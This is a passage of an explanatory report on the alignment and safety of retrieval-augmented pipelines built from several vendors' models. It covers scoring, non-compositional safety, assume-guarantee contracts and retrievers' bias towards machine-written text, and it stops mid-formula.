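# Alignment properties of AI systems built from multiple vendors' models

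## What is a multi-vendor AI pipeline, and what would it mean to align one?

A multi-vendor AI pipeline is a software product in which models from different companies each do part of answering a query. Typically one model searches a collection of documents, a second reorders the results, and a language model writes an answer from the documents at the top of the list. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Companies use it when answers must be based on their own manuals, contracts or case files, which may not have been in a general-purpose language model's training data.

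In this report, a component is one model or data store in the pipeline that could be replaced by another of the same kind. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the language model, search model and document collection in RAG systems as exchangeable parts. A vendor is the company or group that develops and supplies a component. The integrator is the organisation that assembles the components into a product and chooses their settings.

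Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, is an integrator. It uses language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (Grupen, 2026, *Why Harvey is Multi-Model by Design*), and in 2024 it announced a custom search model for legal text from Voyage AI. Notion, the note-taking and workspace company, sorts its search results with a model from Cohere, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

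### One query, step by step

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, offers no search model of its own. Its developer guide *Embeddings* mostly covers products from Voyage AI, which is owned by the database company MongoDB. Anthropic's *Enhancing RAG with contextual retrieval* (2024) gives working code that combines models from Voyage, Cohere and Anthropic. The code calls outdated versions, whose counterparts in the vendors' current documentation are voyage-4, rerank-v5.0-pro and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Haiku 5.5 for high-volume tasks that need a quick response.

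Suppose a software company builds a support assistant from those three, and a customer asks how to configure the timeout settings. The assistant can search the company's corpus of thousands of pages, including two that bear on the question, a configuration guide and a troubleshooting guide. (The question and those two pages come from Anthropic's *Search results*, a guide to passing retrieved text to Claude.)

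Before the customer arrives, the company cuts its pages into short chunks and sends each one to the embedder, a model that turns text into vectors so that texts judged similar lie close together. By default, voyage-4 returns a vector of 1,024 numbers for each chunk, and the company stores it.

When the question comes in, the embedder turns it into a vector too. Voyage first puts the phrase "Represent the query for retrieving supporting documents" in front of it, and it puts a different phrase in front of each chunk. The customer doesn't see either phrase. The company's software then compares the query's vector with each chunk's vector by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding up the products. Voyage scales all its vectors to length 1, so this sum, the dot product, is largest when two vectors point the same way. In a toy example with two numbers instead of 1,024, a query at (0.6,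 0.8) and a chunk of the configuration guide at (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a chunk about billing at (1, 0) has a dot product with the query of only 0.6.

In this first search, Anthropic's code fetches ten times as many chunks as the language model will get, so it fetches 100 to supply ten. An integrator can also search with BM25, a standard keyword-matching method that uses no neural network and is good at finding exact terms such as function names. One variant of the code takes 150 chunks from each kind of search and merges the two lists, giving 80% of the weight to the embedder's ranking.

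The candidates then go to the reranker, a model that processes the query together with each candidate document and reorders the candidates. This is more accurate than using only the embedder's vectors, which were computed for each chunk before the query arrived. It is also slower, so the reranker works only on the shortlist. Cohere says its Rerank 5 models give each document a relevance score between 0 and 1. The retriever is everything that selects documents, whether embedder, keyword search or reranker.

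The system then keeps only the top-k, the k highest-ranked documents. With k set to ten, it drops 90 of the 100 candidates. Anthropic tested its code on 248 queries about nine codebases. The embedder alone put the right chunk in the top ten about 87% of the time. The figure rose to about 95% after Claude had written a line of context for each chunk and Cohere's model had reranked the candidates. In the remaining 5% or so of cases, a language model would have to answer without the passage it needed. Anthropic measured only the retrieval, so these results don't show how the model would answer.

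The company's code then assembles the prompt. It wraps each surviving chunk in a block with a title and a source, then adds the customer's question and usually some instructions about tone and scope. The prompt goes to the generator, the language model that reads the query and the selected documents and writes the answer. If all goes well, Claude replies that the setting is under "Settings > Configuration", that the default is 30 seconds, and that it can be set anywhere from 10 to 120. Claude can also cite the passages it used if the integrator has turned on citations, which are off by default. Because Claude cites whole blocks of text, how the company splits its pages determines how precisely a reader can check the answer.

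Many real pipelines are longer. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, work with nine stages, including rewriting the query before the search and compressing the documents after it.

### Scoring the search and scoring the answer

Evaluators usually grade the two halves of such a pipeline with different numbers. For the retriever a common choice is NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the ten highest-ranked documents are chosen and ordered. Each relevant document earns credit according to its rank i, and the credit shrinks down the list:

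credit at rank i = 1 / log₂(i + 1)

The score is the total credit divided by the total that a perfect ordering would have earned. Suppose exactly two chunks are relevant to the timeout question. A perfect retriever ranks them first and second and earns 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. A retriever that ranks them first and third earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so its NDCG@10 is 1.5 / 1.63, or 0.92. One that ranks them fourth and fifth earns 0.43 + 0.39 = 0.82 and scores 0.50. If the integrator has set k to three, the generator gets neither chunk from this last retriever, even though its score makes it look mediocre rather than useless.

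A common measure for the answer is faithfulness, the share of its claims that the retrieved documents support. Suppose the assistant tells the customer that the default timeout is 30 seconds, that the maximum is 120 seconds, and that changes take effect after a restart. The configuration guide supports the first two claims but doesn't mention restarts, so the answer's faithfulness is 2/3.

Counting claims by hand is slow, so evaluators generally use a judge, a language model that grades a system's outputs. The exact number depends partly on which model is the judge. Levy and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. When they had Claude Opus 4.7 grade 220 examples under the same instructions, the two models' scores correlated at only 0.44. They trust the rankings more than the scores.

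A faithful answer can also be false. If the corpus still holds last year's configuration guide, which gives a default of 60 seconds, and the retriever picks that guide, then the answer "the default is 60 seconds" is faithful to the retrieved text but wrong.

### Who controls what

Four parties each control part of the support assistant. The table covers the case where each vendor runs its own model and the integrator sends text to it.

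| Party | Decides | Receives | Does not receive when a query comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder's vendor | weights, training, version dates, wording added to each text | every chunk and every query | the final ranking, the answer |
| Reranker's vendor | weights, training, version dates | the query and the candidate chunks | the rest of the corpus, the answer |
| Generator's vendor | weights, training, version dates | the finished prompt | the candidates that missed the top-k |
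| Integrator | corpus, prompt, k, score thresholds, choice of vendors | all text that passes between components | weights, training data, the reasons behind a score |

No single party can see the whole pipeline. The integrator sees the most, but it usually can't see inside the models. One exception is voyage-4-nano, a small embedder from Voyage whose weights anyone can download. An integrator that runs this model itself can inspect or retrain it.

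Integrators can also give up some of their control by leaving settings at their defaults. Bedrock, the AWS service for building AI products, offers embedders from Amazon and Cohere (AWS's *Supported models and Regions for Amazon Bedrock knowledge bases*). An integrator can set k, the number of chunks retrieved, anywhere from 1 to 100 (AWS's *KnowledgeBaseVectorSearchConfiguration*) and can write its own prompt template (AWS's *GenerationConfiguration*). If it doesn't set k, Bedrock returns up to five chunks (AWS's *Configure and customize queries and response generation*), so the default limits what the generator reads even if nobody at the integrator considered it.

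### What it would mean for the assembled system to be aligned

Alignment is mostly discussed as a property of a single model, but a pipeline needs a definition that fits the assembled product. A pipeline is aligned if the whole system acts as its integrator and users legitimately intend, within safety limits. "Legitimately" rules out cases such as an integrator wanting its assistant to hide a refund policy from customers. The safety limits rule out helping a user commit a crime. The definition does not settle what should happen when an integrator and a user want different and equally legitimate things, but it is enough to tell most failures from most successes.

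The retriever matters to alignment because its embedder and reranker determine what the generator reads, even though they output only numbers and an ordering and write nothing to the customer. In the case of last year's guide, the generator did its job well, but the current page never reached the prompt, so the customer got the wrong number without anyone intending it.

The retriever can also affect what users hear without picking a false document. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a famous singer. An embedder biased towards men may fetch a page about Michael Jackson, while a corpus biased towards women makes a page about Whitney Houston more likely. Both singers are correct answers, so checking each answer for accuracy would find nothing wrong, but the choice of documents can skew the answers over thousands of such questions. The retriever's selection also determines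 whether pages with dangerous content or an attacker's planted instructions reach the generator.

Government evaluators have started to distinguish models from systems in a similar way. Singapore AISI, a member of the international AI measurement and evaluation network NAAIMES, does so in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (July 2026). The post treats the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it, including retrieval and safety filters. The same fault can look quite different at the two levels. For example, a tendency to make things up may lead a general-purpose model to invent a historical fact and a customer-service chatbot to invent a refund policy. A high rank on a public leaderboard therefore does not show that a model is fit for a given product, since the model may still fail once an integrator adds its own data and retrieval.

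Singapore AISI advises testing the system as its users encounter it, with the same tools and filters in place. This is system evaluation, which tests the assembled pipeline on its final outputs. Component evaluation, which tests one component without the rest of the deployed pipeline, is mainly used for diagnosis. If a system leaks private data, for instance, testing its parts can help show whether the leak happens when it calls a tool or when it writes its output. The post is about systems with one model and software around it. The support assistant has three models, each with its own test scores, so any one model's scores might be used in place of a test of the whole system.

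### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a pipeline can be aligned "through" one of its models could mean that evaluating that model tells us how the whole system behaves, or that adjusting it is enough to correct the system.

Being able to predict a system's behavior from its components doesn't guarantee being able to correct it, or vice versa. If tests show that an embedder almost never finds documents in Korean, they correctly predict that the assistant will serve Korean customers badly. But repairing the embedder might still not be enough, because the generator may also write poor Korean. Conversely, an integrator might be unable to predict from any component's scores how slanted its answers will be, but still be able to remove the slant by adjusting the embedder and checking the final answers until it is gone. Kim and colleagues first ask whether the components' biases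 predict the system's bias, and then, separately, whether retraining the embedder can remove it.

Both claims are about combining models in general, so a company that had built all three models would have to ask the same questions. Separate ownership adds four complications.

First, no one trains the components together. Voyage does not train its embedder on the mistakes Claude makes with the documents the embedder retrieves. Even the result reported for the custom embedder that Voyage built for Harvey, nearly 25% less irrelevant material among the top results, measures only retrieval and does not show how the answers changed.

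Some settings are also hidden from integrators or beyond their control. Cohere lists the architecture of Rerank 5 as proprietary, and the model accepts no instructions that would change how it judges relevance, so an integrator that wants to give newer pages more weight has to do so outside the model. On Bedrock, the platform picks the search strategy by default, and AWS's *ManagedSearchConfiguration* includes an option to let the service choose the reranker.

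Vendors also update their models on their own schedules. AWS's *Rerank 3.5* lists 2 December 2025 as the earliest retirement date on AWS for Cohere's reranker, while AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1 September 2027 for that generator. A component can also change while keeping its old name. Since 1 August 2026, Pinecone, which runs search databases for other companies, has answered requests for Rerank 3.5 with a newer Cohere model whose scores differ, so integrators have to re-tune their thresholds.

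Finally, each vendor has its own terms of use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* sets a 30-day retention period for data sent to those two models, with no zero-retention option. An integrator that has promised its clients that no outside company will keep their text cannot use either model as its generator, regardless of what the vendors of its embedder and reranker allow.

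## If every component is safe, is the whole system safe?

Components that work safely in one pipeline can cause harm when an integrator combines them differently. For example, suppose a hospital wants an assistant that looks up drug doses. It can choose between two retrievers, R1 and R2, and two generators, G1 and G2, each from a different vendor. For every drug, the hospital's corpus has one dosing table for adults and another for children, each labeled with its age group. A nurse asks for the dose of a painkiller for a four-year-old.

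R1 returns every table for the drug, which helps pharmacists who want to compare age groups. R2 returns only the tables for the patient's age group. G1 is fast and answers from the highest-ranked table. G2 is slower because it compares the age label on each table with the question before it answers.

| | G1 (uses the top table) | G2 (checks the age labels) |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (returns all ages) | **Unsafe.** The adult table ranks first, and G1 gives the nurse the adult dose. | **Safe.** G2 skips the adult table and reads the children's table below it. |
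| R2 (returns the patient's age group) | **Safe.** G1 receives only the children's table, so the top table is the right one. | **Safe.** G2 checks a label that R2 has already matched. |

R1's vendor could test its retriever with G2 for a year and see no wrong doses, and G1's vendor could test G1 with R2 and get the same result. Both test reports would be accurate. A hospital that bought R1 and G1 based on those reports would still get adult doses for children, because neither component checks the age.

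Now suppose a regulator keeps a list of approved components, and hospitals may combine any retriever on the list with any generator on it. The regulator must list all four components to permit the safe pairs R1 with G2 and R2 with G1, but hospitals may then also use the unsafe pair R1 with G1. The regulator can prevent this only by removing R1 or G1, which would also ban one of the safe pairs. Better tests of the individual components would not help, because the problem arises whenever each component is simply approved or rejected.

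With four components, a cautious regulator gives up only one safe pair, but the loss can grow with more components. Suppose there are ten retrievers and ten generators, and each retriever is unsafe with exactly one generator, a different one each time. Ninety of the hundred pairs are safe. The regulator can approve only one component from each unsafe pair, so it can approve at most ten. Approving five retrievers and five generators permits the most pairs, but that is only 25 of the 90 safe ones. Testing every pair would avoid this loss, but it takes 100 tests, while testing each component takes 20. Adding ten rerankers would raise the number of possible pipelines to 1,000.

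Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a general version of this for AI agents, meaning language models that can run programs and send each other messages. They call a property compositional if a system has it whenever each of its agents has it. They show that safety is not compositional, because some agents are safe on every input when run alone but unsafe as a pair. They also prove that no set of agents exists for which a pair is safe exactly when both of its members belong to the set. The second result is stronger because it covers every possible list of approved agents, even one drawn up with complete knowledge of each agent. A retriever that only ranks documents isn't an agent in their sense, but their argument about lists depends only on which pairs are safe, so it also applies to the hospital.

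An evaluator can still check the whole system by treating it as one large agent, and if memory and running time are limited, the check will eventually finish. But each added agent multiplies the number of states to check. Three agents with 1,000 possible states each have up to a billion combined states.

None of this depends on who owns the components. The table would be the same if one company had built all four of the hospital's options. But separate ownership makes it more likely that nobody has tried R1 with G1 before the hospital does.

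### Harmless capabilities that combine

The hospital's failure requires both a retriever that passes on the wrong table and a generator that doesn't check it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal account of failures that require several conditions together. It starts from capabilities, which are things a system can do, and rules for which capabilities together make another one available. In Spera's travel-booking example, finding the best price requires the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. An ordinary graph, with arrows from one capability to another, cannot show that all three are necessary. Spera therefore uses a hypergraph, in which a single arrow can start from several capabilities.

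The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything a system that starts with A can eventually do. To compute it, start with A, find every rule whose requirements are all in the set, add what those rules make available, and repeat until nothing new appears:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the results of every rule whose requirements all lie in Cᵢ

The travel system starts with two capabilities, understanding the request and reading the user's profile. After five rounds it has twelve. The last to appear is a discounted bundle, which requires a flight booking, a hotel booking and an insurance quote.

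Spera then marks some capabilities as forbidden and defines a set A as safe if cl(A) contains none of them. The main theorem is that two safe sets can form an unsafe set when someone combines them. The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, where f is forbidden, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f:

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

For instance, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending email outside the company, and f leaking the records. A tool that can only read the records cannot leak them, and neither can a tool that can only send email, but a system with both can. If every rule had only one requirement, two safe tools could not form an unsafe system, because one of them alone could already reach anything the combined system could reach.

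Spera concedes that this is "not a new mathematical observation". Logicians already knew the pattern, and security researchers have spent decades studying attacks that combine permissions. Spera's contribution is to apply it to AI systems and provide methods for checking a combined system. Computing a closure is fast, so an integrator who knew all the rules could check the whole product directly. Knowing the rules is harder, because no one has a complete list of what a language model might do with a given kind of document.

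Joint requirements, the structure behind the theorem, are common in tasks that use several software tools. Spera examined 900 trajectories, which are records of such tasks, from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of them (47.4% on ToolBench and 36.5% on TaskBench), at least one capability needed two or more others at once. These percentages count dependencies rather than safety incidents, so needing both a flight search and a hotel search to find a good price qualifies. They don't measure how often combined systems cause harm, and they don't cover retrieval pipelines as such. An automatic rule identified the dependencies on ToolBench, and the paper lists results from two further datasets as pending. Spera works at Minerva CQ, a company in California, and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods, which creates a commercial interest in the conclusion that checking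 components isn't enough. However, the three-capability proof is short enough for anyone to verify.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Engineers came to a similar view by studying accidents. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told her publisher, MIT Press, that aerospace engineers created the field of system safety in the 1950s for the intercontinental missiles the US was building. She told the trade magazine Control that more and more accidents happen "even though nothing failed", because of how components interact.

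Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for prediction models.) They describe safety as emergent, meaning that it is fairly simple to describe for a whole system but very awkward to describe component by component. They define the system to include the people who operate it and the incentives and habits of the organisations around it, as well as the models.

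One of their cases is close to the hospital's mistake. Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence that it was safe. But the MAX-8 version differed in key ways, and pilots did not learn of the differences. A series of fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year. In the hospital's terms, Boeing offered R1's record with G2 as evidence about R1 with G1.

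Kroll and colleagues see the same error in AI when companies treat a benchmark score as proof of safety, or rely on a model's certification instead of overseeing the system that uses it. They still consider component tests necessary. They chose their cases because they were disasters, so the evidence cannot show how often safe components make an unsafe system. It does show that people have wrongly inferred that a system was safe because each part passed its tests, with disastrous results.

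Software engineers have also found that parts that are valid alone can conflict when combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) traces this problem to work on architectural mismatch from 1995 and feature interaction from 2003. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that in experiments where the same language models deliberated in sequence, the outputs varied dramatically with the order of the models.

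### Contracts between components

The theorems prove only that some safe parts make an unsafe whole. That is a reason not to rely on a list of approved parts, but vendors might still be able to check their parts separately by a better method. Engineers developed such a method, the assume-guarantee contract, with separate suppliers in mind. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) presents contracts as a way to formalise relations between a manufacturer and its suppliers, so that each supplier can develop its subsystem independently. *The Algebra of Contracts* (Incer Romeo, 2022) starts from the difficulty companies have in integrating subsystems from many manufacturers, which has led to recalls of cars and aircraft.

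A contract for a component has two parts. The assumption is what the component needs from its surroundings. The guarantee is what the component will do as long as the assumption holds. For a retriever and a generator, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. If the query meets the retriever's assumption, the retriever's guarantee holds.
2. If the retriever's guarantee holds, the generator's assumption holds.
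3. If the generator's assumption holds, the generator's guarantee holds.

The generator's guarantee therefore holds for every query that meets the retriever's assumption. The retriever's vendor can check step 1 and the generator's vendor can check step 3, each without seeing the other's component. The integrator only has to check step 2, by comparing two documents.

In the hospital, the four contracts might look like this:

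| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The query names a drug and the patient's age | Every table has a correct age label, and one table is for the patient's age group |
| R2 | The query names a drug and the patient's age | The same, and every table is for the patient's age group |
| G1 | Every table is for the patient's age group | The dose is right for the patient's age |
| G2 | Every table has a correct age label, and one table is for the patient's age group | The dose is right for the patient's age |

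R1's guarantee implies G2's assumption but not G1's, while R2's guarantee implies both. The contracts therefore classify all four pairs correctly, which no approved list could do. The argument about lists doesn't apply to contracts because a contract records the condition under which a component is safe, rather than a yes or no.

Spera answers that contracts check a property that someone specified in advance. If nobody at any of the companies had thought about age groups, all the contracts could hold and the child could still get the adult dose. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that a contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. For example, if R1 replaces R2 overnight, G1 cannot violate its contract, however wrong its answers are.

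Retrievers and generators also make mistakes, so a realistic guarantee is a probability. Li, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *TRAQ*, built a working version for question answering. Their retriever returns a set of passages that contains the relevant one with probability at least 1 − a. Their generator, given the relevant passage, produces a set of answers that contains a correct one with probability at least 1 − b. Then

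P(the final set contains a correct answer) ≥ 1 − (a + b)

If the error rates a and b are both 5%, the whole system succeeds at least 90% of the time. The two rates add up because, in the worst case, the retriever and the generator never fail on the same question. Li and colleagues set the thresholds using questions with known answers, and the guarantee held in tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both now old models.

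The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same distribution as the ones used to set the thresholds. Li and colleagues also kept only questions for which the retriever ranked the relevant passage in its top 20 and the generator could produce a correct answer within 30 attempts. Even then, the guarantee is only that the set contains a correct answer, whereas safety would require that it contain no harmful ones.

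*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) measured how often all the stages of a three-stage pipeline succeed together when each stage's threshold is set separately. The pipeline found names in news text, matched them to database entries and sorted them into types, and each stage had a 90% guarantee. If the stages fail independently, all three succeed together only 72.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The measured rate was 86.5%, still below 90%. It fell to 59% when Kotte switched the input from news to Wikipedia and kept the old thresholds. A change in the data can break a statistical guarantee, as *C-RAG* (2024) also points out for retrieval pipelines.

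Kotte tried two repairs. The first required about 96.7% from each of the three stages, so that their error rates add up to 10%, and brought the whole news pipeline to 93.4%. The second set one threshold for all the stages together and brought the pipeline to 96.4%. The second repair requires running the complete pipeline on examples with known answers, so it is already a form of system evaluation. The first comes closer to what separate vendors could do, but a stage's score can depend on the previous stage's output, which a vendor working alone doesn't have.

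Bensalem and colleagues give an exact formula that makes this dependence plain. Their framework has three layers, and for two components it reduces to

P(both guarantees hold) = P(retriever's holds) × P(generator's holds, given that the retriever's does)

The retriever's vendor can estimate the first factor. The second depends on the text that this particular retriever delivers, so G1's vendor cannot expect the same number if it measures with another retriever's documents. Bensalem and colleagues add that the probabilities need new estimates whenever the underlying model changes.

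### Can an assumption cover free text?

Contracts for AI agents work best where the agent's output has a fixed structure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that handles refunds. The contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and it guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. Because a refund is a number, a program can compare it with the limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and requires the agent to attach a proof to each tool call, and software checks the proof before the call runs.

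The vendor of a generator in a RAG pipeline could require every prose passage from the retriever to have a title, a source and a date, and to be under 500 words. Software can check all of that, but a passage can meet these requirements and still be entirely wrong. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) notes the same limit in the structured output formats that language models support, which typically describe an output's syntax and not its meaning. Cohere's promise that its reranker returns a score between 0 and 1 also covers only the form of the output.

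The vendor could instead require that no passage be misleading. That is much closer to what the generator needs, but whether a passage misleads also depends on who reads it. Last year's configuration guide misleads a customer who has this year's software but is correct for one who never upgraded. Bensalem and colleagues would like contracts to tolerate small violations, so that an assumption that is slightly off weakens the guarantee slightly instead of voiding it. This requires a measure of how far apart two meanings are, and they write that no adequate measure yet exists for the kind of text language models handle.

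A judge could decide whether a passage is misleading. The assumption would then be something like "the judge rates every passage as accurate", which is easy to check. But the judge is another component, perhaps from another vendor, and the guarantee then depends on the judge's accuracy. When Levy and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade the same examples, the two models agreed only loosely, which suggests that the choice of judge would matter a good deal.

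Vendors also can't count on a language model to turn a plain-English requirement into a formal one. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. The evidence is thin, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating, so the exact percentages may change.

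Contracts are still useful for any property an integrator can label. The hospital's contracts work because someone marked each table with an age group. Dates, languages and access rights can work the same way if the labels are correct. But labels on individual documents can't prevent every unsafe answer, because a generator can sometimes produce one from documents that are all safe.

They also cannot catch a bias like the one in Kim and colleagues' example of the famous singer, because no label on a single page would reveal that a retriever favours men. The assumption would have to describe the retriever's choices over many queries, for example that 45% to 55% of the top-ranked pages are about women when the query mentions no gender. A vendor could test this on its own corpus, but the figure could change once an integrator loaded different documents.

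## What do embedders and rerankers favour when they choose documents?

A vendor has to know what its retriever favours before it can guarantee anything about the retriever's choices. Embedders and rerankers are meant to favour documents relevant to the query, but they learn relevance from examples and also pick up other patterns in those examples. One consequence, which researchers have studied since 2023, is that many of them rank text written by language models above human text with the same meaning.

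### How training defines relevance

Vendors usually build an embedder by fine-tuning a language model (training it further) on pairs of a query and a passage that answers it. A common source of pairs is MS MARCO, a public Microsoft dataset in which people marked passages that answered real search queries. Contrastive training adjusts the embedder to place each query closer to its marked passage than to other passages, called negatives.

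Suppose the embedder gives the marked passage a similarity of 0.80 to the query and gives two negatives 0.78 and 0.70. The training software multiplies each similarity by a constant, here 20, and turns the results into a probability that the marked passage is the right one:

P = e^16 / (e^16 + e^15.6 + e^14) = 0.55

The penalty is −ln(0.55), about 0.6, and it shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1. The software changes the embedder's weights slightly to reduce the penalty, which moves the marked passage closer to the query and the negatives further from it.

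The easiest negatives to obtain are the passages that belong to other queries in the same batch. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, trained embedders on 75 queries at a time, so each query had 74 such negatives. Trainers often add hard negatives, which are passages that a search engine ranks highly for the query but that nobody marked as relevant. Annotators read only a small part of a collection, so a hard negative may be a good answer that no one read.

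A reranker learns from the same kind of labels. Training raises its scores for marked passages and lowers its scores for the rest. In both models, any feature that tends to distinguish marked passages from unmarked ones can affect the scores, even if it is unrelated to the query.

A small effect on the scores can be enough, because the top-k is a cut-off. Suppose the support assistant has k set to three, and its embedder gives four chunks these invented similarities to the question about timeouts:

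| Rank | Chunk | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Troubleshooting guide, section on slow connections | 0.84 |
| 2 | Announcement of the timeout feature | 0.82 |
| 3 | Machine-written summary of last year's configuration guide | 0.80 |
| 4 | This year's configuration guide, written by an engineer | 0.79 |

The generator receives only the first three documents. The current guide scores 0.01 too low to be included in the prompt, and a gap of 0.5 would have had the same effect.

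### The first findings on machine-written text

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, were the first to measure the preference. They used Llama 2 to rewrite every passage in two collections: SciFact, which holds abstracts of scientific papers, and NQ320K, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia pages. They also used ChatGPT to rewrite SciFact. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran the usual searches. Annotators checked 50 examples from each collection and found the two versions equally relevant in 98% to 100% of cases, although the annotators were the researchers and their colleagues.

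They scored each ranking twice with NDCG, once counting only the human-written passages as relevant and once only the machine-written ones, and compared the two scores:

relative difference = (human score − machine score) / average of the two × 100%

A negative number means that machine-written text ranks higher. For ANCE, an embedder from 2020, the scores for the first-ranked document on SciFact were 15.3 for human-written text and 24.7 for machine-written text. The relative difference is the gap divided by the mean, −9.4 / 20.0, or −47%. All four embedders favoured Llama 2's rewrites, with relative differences between −25.5% and −47.0% on SciFact and between −7.1% and −51.8% on NQ320K. BM25 favoured human-written text, at +23.9% and +16.5%. On ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact, it showed no preference for first place, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025)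 also describes keyword search's preferences as variable.

Dai and colleagues suspected that the cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine-written text has lower perplexity, and embedders might favour it because they are themselves built from language models. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this idea and compared the embedders' bias with similar biases in language models that act as judges. This was the standard explanation for a while.

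### Two studies from 2026

All four of those embedders were trained on MS MARCO. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) therefore compares embedders before and after that training. It uses E5, Contriever and two versions of AugTriever because each has a usable early version trained without human relevance labels. The table gives the relative difference, in percent, for the first-ranked document on the same passages that Dai and colleagues used.

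| Embedder | SciFact, no labels | SciFact, after MS MARCO | NQ320K, no labels | NQ320K, after MS MARCO | NQ320K, after training on NQ320K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 | +43.7 |
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 | +96.4 |
| AugTriever TQGen+ | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 | +46.4 |
| AugTriever All | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 | +32.6 |

When trained without labels, the embedders favoured machine-written text in four of the eight cases. After training on MS MARCO, they did so in seven. In three of the eight cases, though, the embedder moved towards human-written text, so Xion and Nejdl overstate the shift when they call it consistent. Three of the four embedders also became much worse at searching. AugTriever All's score for human-written SciFact passages in the top five fell from 41.1 to 6.3, so its later preferences come from a model that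 had mostly stopped finding the right documents. Contriever gives the clearest evidence because it searched about as well as before on SciFact and better on NQ320K, and its preference reversed on both.

After training on NQ320K, by contrast, all four embedders favoured human text on that collection, three of them more than before and E5 slightly less. So relevance labels don't always push an embedder towards machine-written text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on Llama 2's rewrites of the same passages, its score was −49.7 instead of +96.4. Training on SciFact gave mixed results. Xion and Nejdl leave open why one human-written dataset pushes embedders towards machine text and another doesn't.

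Huang and colleagues ran a larger study, with 13 embedders and 14 datasets. They weighted the top five passages by rank, as NDCG does, and subtracted the machine-written share of the total weight from the human-written share. A result of −0.10 means that machine-written passages had 55% of the weight and human-written ones had 45%.

Five of the 13 were search models trained mainly on relevance labels such as MS MARCO's. Each favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, with averages between −0.10 and −0.12. Five general-purpose embedders, which learn from a broader mix of data, did not all favour the same kind of text. GTE, from Alibaba, favoured machine-written text on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE, from the Chinese company NetEase Youdao, favoured human text on 12. An integrator could reverse its pipeline's preference just by replacing one with the other.

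Huang and colleagues also trained three label-free embedders on MS MARCO. Training shifted the preference towards machine-written text in 34 of 42 combinations, and 38 of the 42 favoured it afterwards. Contriever's score on MS MARCO's own passages, for instance, fell from +0.280 to +0.012. The rewrites were usually shorter than the originals, which might have explained the preference, so they had another model produce rewrites 3% to 45% longer than the human versions. With these, the label-trained models' preference shrank, often by a lot, and flipped in a few combinations, but most still favoured the machine's version.

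Perplexity is a poor explanation for which passages embedders prefer. Xion and Nejdl took pairs of passages with the same meaning and checked how often the embedder gave the higher score to the one with lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to that embedder. If perplexity drove the preference, this should happen well over half the time, but the rates were near 50% or below, including 42.2% for Contriever on SciFact. Huang and colleagues found a link between perplexity and scores across 57.6 million query-document pairs, but the correlations were only −0.02 to −0.03, which account for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores.

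### The shortcut account

Huang and colleagues propose that embedders learn to prefer machine-written text from the relevance labels in their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages people marked as relevant are on average more fluent than the rest of the collection and use slightly more specific words. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. An embedder that learns to favour this style will therefore favour machine-written text too, even if its training data contained none.

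The mathematics of contrastive training leads to the same prediction. For passages whose content fits the query equally well, the score that minimises the penalty includes an extra term:

ln(share of marked passages with a feature / share of negatives with it)

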